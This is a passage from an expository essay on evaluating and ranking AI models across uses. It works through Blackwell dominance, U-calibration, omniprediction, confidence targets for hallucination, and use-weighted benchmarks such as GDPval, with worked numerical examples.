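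They argue that this definition avoids two doubtful assumptions: that a fixed set of tasks represents ability, and that a single capacity called intelligence explains success across tasks. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who tests only handball and badminton may end up with a robot that can't play polo, and an engineer who looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" may never find it. Measuring performance across all three sports requires neither assumption. They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as an intelligence test, did not necessarily do better in Arena's votes on chatbot answers.

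Generality in this sense is a real property, and a developer who can't predict what customers will do has good reason to want it. But measuring it still requires somebody to choose the use distribution $Q$. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", which leaves open what the sample should represent. The performance scale also requires choosing a loss within each task, and it makes total failure at symptom triage exactly as bad as total failure at drafting an email.

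They also offer a proof that testing on $n$ tasks rather than one reduces the estimation error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. This concerns how precisely testers can estimate the average for a given $Q$, not whether $Q$ is the right choice. The final bound is also too optimistic, because it omits an error term from an earlier step in the proof that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. Testers who have tried five tasks will not learn much about a sixth by collecting a million more examples of each.

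Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide whether a model fails at trivial tasks or only at the hardest ones. They therefore add a second measure, based on earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. A high value is supposed to mean that the model succeeds reliably up to some level and fails above it.

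On its own, the measure can give odd results. Under its formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond scores 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores 0.11, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models that succeed about equally often overall. It also doesn't reflect the stakes of a question. Whether chest pain needs an ambulance may be an easy question, but a wrong answer can be fatal.

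### Measuring what people gain

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, also distrust benchmarks but conclude the opposite, that evaluators should be more specific and measure how much a system helps particular people rather than how good its outputs look. They collected 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which benchmark results did not match practical value. For instance, code-generating systems with high test scores introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions.

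They identify three recurring mistakes. Evaluators measure something easy instead of what they care about, treat good performance with the AI's help as lasting skill, and report averages that hide failures for particular groups.

Their alternative is utility, defined as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because of the system. For each combination of person, goal and setting, evaluators compare measures such as decision quality and retention, either with and without the system or before and after using it. In a hypothetical example, a company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that the assistant's code passes 89% of tests and that engineers finish work 32% faster. But junior engineers might learn less and security engineers might have more flaws to find, and a single average would not show either effect.

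This approach is similar to decision-analytic evaluation and assumes that an evaluation needs a use. But naming the use is not enough. Mondal and Bhardwaj's evidence includes the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which had a clear purpose and strong results in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

The approach also doesn't solve the problem of general-purpose models. The number of people, goals and settings is unlimited, and measuring lasting skill takes so long that the developer may replace the model in the meantime. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a decision to deploy ultimately requires an ordering. They suggest using a weighted total, with different weights for different people and settings, but warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". They offer no weights for combining unrelated uses. Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*,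 would add more things to weigh, since a capable model can still be useless if it is too slow or expensive.

### Dominance

One kind of ranking needs no choice among uses and no weights. A model dominates another if it is at least as good in every use considered and better in some. Add to the earlier example a model C, with expected losses per request of 2 for emails, 5 for code review and 35 for triage. Model A's losses are 1, 2 and 30, so A dominates C, and an evaluator can drop C from the list without asking what anyone wants a model for. (C might still be worth having if it were much cheaper, but then its price should have been part of the loss.)

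A has the lower loss on emails and code, and B has the lower loss on triage, so neither dominates the other. How closely the rankings of real models agree across work activities is an empirical question.

Dominance still depends on which uses are listed and on the loss chosen for each. If triage is left off the list, A dominates B. A also dominates B if a missed emergency costs €2,000 instead of €20,000, because A is then better for triage too. A more secure ranking would have to hold for every possible loss, and the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking exists.

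### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell compared experiments, his term for sources of information whose signals depend probabilistically on the true state of the world. A medical test is one example, and a model's answer to a yes-or-no question is another. One experiment is more informative than another if people can do at least as well with it in every decision problem, whatever their possible actions, losses and initial beliefs.

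The theorem removes the need to check every decision problem, which would be impossible. It shows that one source is more informative than another exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means randomly replacing each signal with another, using probabilities that depend only on the original signal and not on the truth behind it.

A test that is right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones is at least as useful as a test that is right for 80% of each, whatever decision it is used for. Anyone with the 90% test could imitate the 80% test by flipping one result in eight at random, which would make the results right 80% of the time for both groups ($0.9 \times 7/8 + 0.1 \times 1/8 = 0.8$).

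The garbled source can have a lower rate of one kind of error than the original. If a doctor ignores half of the 90% test's positive results at random, the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of ill patients detected falls from 90% to 45%. No decision-maker should prefer another test with those error rates to the 90% test, even though it has fewer false positives.

Garbling a source never makes it more useful. More surprisingly, if neither of two sources is a garbled version of the other, each is better in some decision problem. Blackwell proved this for problems with two possible states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), building on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Sherman and Stein extended the result to more states when the number of possible signals is finite, and Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction on signals in *Equivalent Comparisons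 of Experiments* (1953).

### Models A and B under the theorem

The theorem can be applied to triage alone, leaving emails and code aside. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests are real emergencies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Other people sent to hospital | 200 of 9,900 | 600 of 9,900 |
| Chance of an emergency if sent to hospital | 30% | 14% |
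| Chance of an emergency if told to stay at home | 0.14% | 0.02% |

In Blackwell's test for two states and two signals, the more informative source must have an upper probability at least as high as the other's and a lower probability at least as low. A's upper probability is higher than B's (30% against 14%), but so is its lower probability (0.14% against 0.02%), so neither source is more informative. Changing the assumed number of emergencies would not alter this.

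Adjusting each model to detect as many emergencies as the other shows why. Ignoring about one in eight of B's hospital recommendations at random would leave 86 emergencies detected, the same as A, but about 527 unnecessary visits, compared with A's 200. To match B's 98 emergencies, A would have to send to hospital, at random, six in seven of the people it now tells to stay at home. This would lead to about 8,500 unnecessary visits, compared with B's 600.

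So even for triage, some users should prefer A and others B. If people decide for themselves when to follow the advice, B is better for thresholds from about 0.02% to 2.9%, and A is better from there to about 30%. The costs of €20,000 and €2,000 gave opposite rankings because their thresholds, 0.5% and nearly 5%, are on different sides of 2.9%.

Models that give probabilities can be just as hard to rank. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes two imaginary systems that estimate the probability that a blood cell is cancerous, when half of the cells are. The first gives a probability of 0% for a sixth of the cells, 100% for another sixth and 50% for the rest. The second gives 21% for half of the cells and 79% for the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.167. But the first system has the lower expected loss at a threshold of 25% (0.083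 against 0.106), and the second has the lower expected loss at 50% (0.106 against 0.167). The paper concludes that without Blackwell's kind of dominance there is "no context-free ranking".

For calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes, evaluators can check for dominance by comparing ROC curves, which plot each forecaster's detection rate against its false-positive rate. As *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains, comparing these curves is equivalent to comparing the forecasters under every proper scoring rule. If one forecaster's curve is never below the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under all of them. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the rule.

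### What the theorem assumes

The decision-maker in the theorem minimises expected loss and knows exactly how reliable each source is. A test that is always wrong is therefore as informative as one that is always right, because an ideal user would reverse its results. Real users might not know to do that. Börgers (2023) explains in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* that the definition also lets decision-makers randomise between actions, since otherwise pure noise could appear useful.

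*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows how much the assumption of an ideal user can matter. The researchers took an image classifier that was 94% accurate but underconfident, and made a well-calibrated version by stretching its probabilities away from 50%. By Blackwell's criterion, the two versions are equally informative, because anyone who knew the formula could convert one into the other, apart from rounding. Each novice then practised judging blood cells while seeing one of the versions or the classifier's yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the underconfident version had become better calibrated, and their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

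The theorem also concerns one person deciding alone. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) defines a separate ordering for people who learn from one another's choices. A limit that matters more for language models is that the theorem treats an output purely as information about some state of the world. That fits a diagnosis or a forecast, but people use an email or a computer program directly, so its value doesn't come only from the information it gives them.

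### Why so few pairs can be ranked

Requiring agreement across all decision problems is very demanding, and *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) calls the resulting order "severely partial". The requirement is even harder to satisfy with more than two states. In an example based on one of Blackwell's, a strong test is positive for none of the healthy patients, half of those with a mild illness and all of those with a severe one. It is more informative than a much weaker test that is positive for 30%, 50% and 70% of the three groups. If the weaker test's middle figure changes from 50% to 51%, the ranking no longer holds. Garbling the strong test always produces a middle figure exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't produce 51%. Some decision problem must then favour the weak test. People ask general-purpose models about far more than three states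 of the world, so exact dominance across all possible decisions will be rare.

Researchers can rank more pairs of sources by using weaker requirements than Blackwell's order does. One option is to consider only some kinds of loss. The Lehmann order covers problems in which higher signals consistently favour higher actions, and it ranks some pairs that Blackwell's order can't. Another option is to change the assumption about how people decide. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) compares sources by the best payoff a decision-maker can guarantee in the worst case, which also ranks strictly more pairs than Blackwell's order.

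For triage, an evaluator would only need to rule out some thresholds, not settle on an exact one. If everyone relying on the advice has a threshold below 2.9%, B is at least as good as A for all of them. But ruling out higher thresholds requires knowing something about the use, such as what a hospital visit involves and what happens to people who stay at home.

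## Leaving the loss to whoever uses the model

The person who relies on a prediction usually knows how bad a mistake would be, even if the evaluator doesn't. Some computer scientists have therefore proposed that the model supply probabilities, each user combine them with their own loss, and the evaluator check only that the probabilities are good enough for any loss a user might have. Weather services already work this way. They publish a 30% chance of rain without knowing whether a reader is deciding to carry an umbrella or to pour concrete.

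### Forecasts for an unknown agent

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as a repeated game. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain. An agent, meaning whoever acts on the forecast, takes the action that would be best if that probability were correct. It then rains or stays dry, and the agent receives a payoff between −1 and 1. The forecaster doesn't know the agent's options or payoffs.

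The comparator is a constant forecast equal to the share of rainy days over the whole period. An agent's regret is how much less it earns by following the forecaster than by following this constant forecast.

Kleinberg and colleagues show with a counterexample that a good Brier score does not keep every agent's regret low. It rains on half of the days. The forecaster always says either 0% or 100%, and is right on 80% of both wet and dry days. The average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day.

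Suppose an agent has to bet every day on rain or dry weather. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Rain is the better bet whenever its probability is above 10%. With the constant forecast of 50%, the agent always bets on rain and earns an average of 0.4 a day. With the other forecasts, the agent bets on dry weather whenever the forecast is 0%, and it rains on a fifth of those days. Average earnings fall to 0.3, even though these forecasts have a better Brier score.

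For similar bets with other thresholds, the same calculation gives a regret of $0.2 - v$ per day at a threshold $v$ of up to 50%, and the results above 50% mirror those below. Agents with thresholds under 20% or over 80% would do better with the constant forecast, and those in between would do better with the forecaster. The average regret over all thresholds is −0.05, which equals the difference between the two Brier scores, but an agent whose threshold is 10% still has a regret of 0.1 per day.

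Switching to another score wouldn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper scoring rule, a forecaster can match the constant forecast's score and still leave some agent with large regret.

### Why calibration is more than agents need

Calibration does protect every agent. The forecaster in the example is badly calibrated, because it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0%. If the forecaster said 20% instead of 0%, and 80% instead of 100%, the agent with the 10% threshold would bet on rain every day and earn 0.4 again. In general, an agent's total regret is at most four times the total calibration error. To calculate this error, evaluators group the days by forecast, compare the expected number of rainy days in each group with the actual number, and add up the differences.

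But forecasts can be badly calibrated without hurting anyone. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every day and it rains on half the days, so the calibration is perfect. Now suppose each forecast is shifted by a slightly different, tiny amount, up on days when it will rain and down on the others. The new forecasts are a little better for every agent. But no two are the same, so grouping days by forecast puts each day in its own group, where it rained either 0% or 100% of the time. The calibration error jumps from zero to almost 0.5 per day.

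Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure the harm to agents directly. Every agent corresponds to a proper scoring rule, whose penalty is minus the agent's payoff. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any such rule:

$$\text{UCal} = \sup_{\ell}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(p_t,x_t)-\ell(\beta,x_t)\big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast on day $t$, $x_t$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, and $\beta$ is the share of rainy days. The supremum (roughly, the maximum) is over all proper scoring rules with values between −1 and 1. Every agent's average regret shrinks towards zero if and only if the U-calibration error grows more slowly than the number of days.

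### V-shaped rules and the √T rate

There are infinitely many bounded proper scoring rules, but evaluators need only the simplest ones, which are V-shaped. A V-shaped rule represents an agent with two actions and one threshold, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a loss of 1 for a miss and $\gamma$ for a false alarm, so $\gamma$ is the ratio of the two losses. The name comes from the graph of the expected penalty, $-|p-v|$, which is an upside-down V with its point at the threshold $v$.

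Proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold decisions, and for bounded rules the weights sum to at most 2, so the regret under any bounded rule is at most twice the largest regret under a V-shaped rule. An evaluator can plot regret against the threshold, much like a decision curve, and the highest point gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two. In the betting example, regret approaches its maximum of 0.2 per day as the threshold nears 0% or 100%.

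A forecaster can keep the expected U-calibration error to some multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ days, even if an adversary chooses the weather in advance. For a million forecasts, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, or 0.001 per forecast. The corresponding figure for standard methods of full calibration is $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, and no method can guarantee better than $T^{0.528}$, or about 1,470. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

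The method for yes-or-no events takes the average of past outcomes and adds random noise. The noise is needed because an adversary who could work out each forecast in advance could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. But noise also makes the forecasts worse for some users. Frongillo and colleagues show that the existing methods have a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even under the Brier score, where predicting the past average achieves $\log T$, about 14 for a million forecasts. Users with that kind of loss would do better to make their own forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues' method adjusts the noise over time and achieves close to the better rate for each kind of loss.

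U-calibration is a poor way to rank forecasters, though. Someone who correctly predicts whether it will rain each day has a U-calibration error of zero, and so does someone who says 50% every day in a place where it rains half the time. A low score only shows that no agent would have done much better with a constant forecast.

### Many losses for one population

A constant forecast is too weak a comparator for something like a sepsis predictor, which has access to each patient's records. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead compares a model with the best of a whole class $H$ of rival prediction rules that use the same information. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define an omnipredictor as a model $p$ that satisfies

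$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon$$

for every loss $\ell$ in a chosen class. Here $x$ is the information about a case, $y$ is the outcome (0 or 1), and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The function $k_\ell$ is the user's part of the work, which researchers call post-processing. It converts the model's probability into the action with the lowest expected loss:

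$$k_\ell(p)=\arg\min_a\ \big[\,p\,\ell(a,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(a,0)\,\big].$$

This is the same calculation as in the umbrella problem. The user needs to know their own losses but doesn't need any data. Someone with a squared-error loss leaves the probability as it is, and someone with an absolute-error loss rounds it to 0 or 1. Because different losses call for different outputs, a model that had already rounded the probability couldn't serve everyone.

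The true probability of the outcome, given everything in $x$, would be an omnipredictor for any class of losses. Nobody can learn it exactly from limited data, but a much rougher model will do. If outcomes were random draws from the model's own probabilities, no rule could beat the post-processed predictions. If the real expected losses of the post-processed model and of every rival rule are within $\varepsilon$ of their values in that imaginary world, then no rival can be better by more than $2\varepsilon$ in the real one. The model can therefore be wrong about individual patients, as long as replacing the real outcomes with draws from its probabilities barely changes these expected losses.

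An earlier method from 2023 kept the loss open, but the number of cases it needed grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the developer knows the loss in advance. For a tolerance of 0.1, and again ignoring constants, that is 10 billion cases against 100. Okoroafor and colleagues closed nearly all of this gap with a weaker form of calibration that needs to hold only for proper losses. Their result covers every bounded loss that doesn't swing up and down too much as the prediction changes, which includes all bounded proper scoring rules.

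### Many losses and many groups

Users also differ in which cases they care about. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, give the example of a model that predicts some adverse medical event from health records. Intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries all want to use it, but they have different losses and deal with different, possibly overlapping groups of patients. A panpredictor has to work for every loss in the class and every group $g$ on a list:

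$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\mid g\big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\mid g\big]+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_g}},$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the data. The rival can now be a different rule for each group and loss, so a discharge planner couldn't have done much better by training a separate model from the same class.

The number of cases needed for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the model may choose at random between several predictors, and as $1/\varepsilon^3$ if it must always give the same patient the same answer. At a tolerance of 0.01, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000,000 cases, ignoring constants, logarithmic terms and the complexity of the groups and rival rules. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate matches the best possible for one loss and one population. The $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate improved on the previous best of $1/\varepsilon^4$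 for non-random omnipredictors, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) has since given an optimal method for that case.

The last term in the definition makes the tolerance much larger for rare uses. A group that makes up 1% of the data gets a tolerance of $10\varepsilon$, because $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$.

| Group's share of the data | Tolerance | Tolerance if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
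|---|---|---|
| 100% | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| 25% | $2\varepsilon$ | 0.02 |
| 1% | $10\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | $100\varepsilon$ | 1 |

Under the paper's assumptions, the losses of two predictions for the same case cannot differ by more than 1, so the guarantee in the bottom row rules nothing out. This is due to a lack of data. A group with a 1% share has only 100 of the 10,000 patients, and averages over 100 cases are ten times less precise than averages over 10,000. Reducing that group's tolerance to 0.01 would take a hundred times as much data at the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate and a thousand times as much at the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate.

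So rare uses get the least protection, even when the stakes are high. Developers could collect more cases from a rare group, but they would need to know beforehand that the group mattered.

### Where the guarantees stop

Losses have to stay within a fixed range, so a user who measures them in euros must rescale them. In the symptom triage example, if the €20,000 cost of a missed emergency becomes 1, the €100 cost of a needless hospital visit becomes 0.005. A tolerance of 0.01 then equals €200 per request, but a health service could send everybody to hospital for less than €100 per request, so a model could meet the guarantee and be no more useful than sending everybody to hospital. A tolerance of 0.0005, or €10, would be more informative, but at the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate it requires about 4 million cases, or 400 million if triage requests make up 1% of the data. The theorems don't cover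 log loss, because it has no upper limit.

Developers also have to specify the losses, groups and rival rules in advance. This hardly restricts the losses, because the class can include nearly all the standard ones. It is a bigger problem for groups, because the guarantee doesn't cover a group that nobody listed or a population missing from the data. All the groups also share one outcome, so a model that predicts deaths in hospital can serve many people who care about those deaths, but a software company can't use it to check whether its code is safe.

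Like Blackwell's theorem, these results assume that users make the best possible use of the information. They also assume that users know their own losses, but even a perfectly rational user may not know how much harm an error would do, especially to somebody else.

The results so far are for yes-or-no outcomes, and the theory becomes harder with more than two possible outcomes. Checking each outcome separately no longer works. Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts for three outcomes that are perfectly calibrated for each one taken alone, but one agent who follows them earns only 4.33 per round, compared with 4.67 from following a constant forecast.

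They prove that with four or more outcomes, no smoothly varying family of scoring rules with a finite number of parameters can replace the V-shaped rules by generating all the others through mixing. An evaluator therefore can't build every rule's regret out of such a family, but can still compute the U-calibration error by solving an optimisation problem. Forecasting for an unknown agent also remains possible. The same paper gives a method whose expected regret under any particular rule is of order $K\sqrt{T}$ for $K$ outcomes, and according to Frongillo and colleagues, later work reduced this to $\sqrt{KT}$.

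*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two outcomes, where many of the properties that make the yes-or-no case manageable no longer hold. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) describes a natural way to construct such predictions without reference to a loss, though earlier researchers had shown that this method can fail. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether panprediction with more than two outcomes needs extra data.

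Free text is much harder to handle this way. A regret of $\sqrt{KT}$ is small per forecast only when there are many more forecasts than outcomes, and even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ possible sequences of ten words. The more basic problem is that a text usually isn't a forecast. A discharge letter doesn't list the probabilities of possible events, and no formula can turn such probabilities into the letter a particular doctor needs. Language models do calculate a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue, not whether the text is true or useful.

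### Stating the penalty in the question

A simpler approach for chatbots is to treat each question as a choice between answering and saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with even a 1% chance of being right should therefore guess. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, gave three different wrong titles.

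They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer is right with probability $q$, its expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. So answering pays only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the target. Some national exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

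This is equivalent to the threshold rule for treating patients. Answering corresponds to treating, and a wrong answer corresponds to a false positive. The average score per question has the same formula as net benefit, with $t$ as the threshold.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model answers all of them, getting 70 right and 30 wrong. A more cautious model gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The target doesn't affect how either model behaves.

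| Target | Points lost per wrong answer | Always answers | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 10 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The top row is ordinary accuracy, the only row in which the model that always answers ranks first.

A model that read the target and adjusted to it could do well in every row, so Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty openly. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to use one level of caution, which can't be best for every penalty unless the model is always right. They agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Such targets are enough to test whether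 a model can adjust its caution, but somebody still has to choose the target when the model is in use.

Few established benchmarks worked this way when Kalai and colleagues examined ten of them in 2025. Nine, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

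### Can a model follow the target?

Early attempts to train models to follow a stated target failed. Wu and colleagues put a random target in each training question and used the penalty that matched it, but their model made about the same number of errors whatever the target was. Other researchers suspected that a single model lacked the capacity to learn every level of caution.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to the training method instead. The method generates several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the responses are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a target of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the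 size of the penalty no longer affects training. It can have an effect only in groups that also include an "I don't know", and these were rare.

Their solution is to leave out the division. Large penalties then dominate the training, so they gradually rescale the rewards until a correct answer gets a reward of $1-t$ and a wrong one gets a penalty of $t$. These are the same weights given to a missed case and a false alarm in medicine, and the rescaling doesn't change when the model should answer.

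They tested a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier methods hardly changed. So a single model can learn to respond to the target, but this one fell well short of 90% accuracy when the target was 0.9. On a 100-question test with those averages, it would get about 41 answers right and 10 wrong, and score about −46 at the 0.9 target. That is much better than the −178 it would score by behaving as it did at 0.1, but never answering would score higher still.

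Accuracy above the target wouldn't prove that the model had chosen correctly when to answer, either. If half of its answers are certain to be right and the other half each have an 80% chance of being right, it is 90% accurate overall. But at a target of 0.9, the less certain answers each lose a point on average, so the model should have declined to give them.

### One number for every kind of mistake

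A confidence target lets users say how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, but it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their symptoms are an emergency, and the chance that they are is 3%. "No" has a 97% chance of being right, so the chatbot should give that answer even at a target of 0.9. But if a missed emergency costs €20,000, the person should go to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 0.5%, as it is here. Raising the target to 0.99 would only change the answer to "I don't know". It would be more useful to tell the person that the chance is 3%, so they could compare it with their own threshold.

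Confidence targets also don't determine how to rank models for the public as a whole. In the invented test, the model that always answers is better at targets below 0.375, and the cautious model is better above that. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each target.

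## Averaging over a distribution of uses

Averaging over uses gives a single ranking, provided that somebody chooses a weight for each use. Let $w_u$ be the weight of use $u$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $L_u(M)$ be the expected loss per request when people use model $M$ for it. The model's score is

$$S(M)=\sum_u w_u\,L_u(M),$$

and the model with the lowest score ranks first. The weights form the use distribution. Usually they are the share of requests that falls to each use, but they can also be shares of some other total, such as wages.

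Suppose 70% of requests are for emails, 28% for code review and 2% for symptom triage. Model A's score is $0.70\times1+0.28\times2+0.02\times30=1.86$, and model B's is $0.70\times2+0.28\times4+0.02\times10=2.72$. If triage grows to 10% and the other two uses stay in the same proportion, B has the lower score.

| Emails | Code review | Triage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 2% | 1.86 | 2.72 |
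| 64.3% | 25.7% | 10% | 4.16 | 3.31 |

The ranking changes when triage makes up about 6% of requests. B costs about €1.29 more per request than A on emails and code together, and A costs €20 more than B on triage. If $t$ is triage's share of requests, the two differences cancel when $20t = 1.29(1-t)$, which gives $t \approx 0.06$.

If the weights are request shares and the loss is the full cost of errors, the score multiplied by the number of requests is the total cost of the model's errors. With the first mix, using A instead of B for a million requests would save €860,000. A regulator or a large buyer therefore has good reason to care about the average, as long as the shares and the costs are right.

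### Requests, wages and stakes

Weighting every request equally favours whoever sends the most. A company whose software sends a thousand requests an hour counts for far more than a parent who asks one question about a sick child. An evaluator could weight every user equally instead, but would then have to decide whether the company is one user or several hundred.

Weighting by wages or economic output values each use by what employers pay for the work. Anthropic's June report on Claude use (Anthropic, 2026) gives hourly wages of $80 for marketing managers and $37 for editors, so an hour of a manager's work would count for more than twice as much as an hour of an editor's. Unpaid activities wouldn't count at all. Someone at home who asks whether a chest pain is an emergency isn't paid to ask, so triage would drop out of the average and A would win.

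Workers may have different priorities from their employers. *JobBench* (2026) chooses tasks that workers want to delegate, and criticises benchmarks that choose them by economic value for "telling a replacement story".

Weighting uses by their stakes gives more influence to the people whom errors could hurt. But the weights should include stakes only if the loss within each use leaves them out, as an error rate does. Otherwise the stakes are counted twice. Triage losses of 30 and 10, for example, already include the €20,000 cost of a missed emergency, so triage needs no extra weight for that cost.

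Even then, the weights may not fix the loss. In 10,000 triage requests, A gives wrong advice 214 times (14 missed emergencies and 200 needless hospital visits) and B gives wrong advice 602 times. A has the lower error rate, so giving triage more weight would only favor A further. But B has the lower loss, because it misses fewer emergencies and a missed emergency is 200 times as bad as a needless visit. A weight on triage as a whole can't account for this difference because it scales both kinds of error equally.

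### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent attempt to choose tasks by economic value. It covers up to five occupations from each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer.

They chose the occupations using O\*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs down into tasks. The language model GPT-4o classified each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 occupations that qualified earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. These tasks take an expert seven hours on average. To grade a model, other professionals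 compare its work with a human expert's without being told which is which.

Wages determine which occupations are included but have little influence after that. Each included occupation contributes five of the 220 public tasks, whether it barely made the list or has the largest payroll in the country, while an occupation that just missed the list has a weight of zero.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. That value is roughly what it costs to have somebody do the task, which can be very different from the harm of doing it badly. At the $68 an hour that Anthropic gives for pharmacists, ten minutes of checking a prescription is worth about $11, but a mistake could kill the patient.

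The mix of tasks probably affected GDPval's ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 came first of the seven models in the original test, and its work matched or beat the human expert's 47.6% of the time. It did better than GPT-5 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. GPT-5 could have come first on a set with more plain-text tasks.

GDPval also leaves out a lot of work, including manual labour and anything that depends on personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares it with two other benchmarks of economically valuable work. In February 2026 the best model scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists largely of freelance design and multimedia projects. Estimates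 of how much valuable work AI can do therefore depend heavily on the benchmark, although the mix of work explains only part of the gap because the three benchmarks also use different grading methods.

### EconEvals

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to cover all occupations rather than select the most valuable ones. Their evaluation suite, EconEvals, uses O\*NET's list of 2,087 work activities, such as "Maintain medical records", which together span 1,016 occupations.

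They searched 4,499,105 real conversations from public datasets for requests that matched each activity. They found at least 50 suitable requests for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the list. A more thorough search might have reached 38.6%, but at about 300 times the cost.

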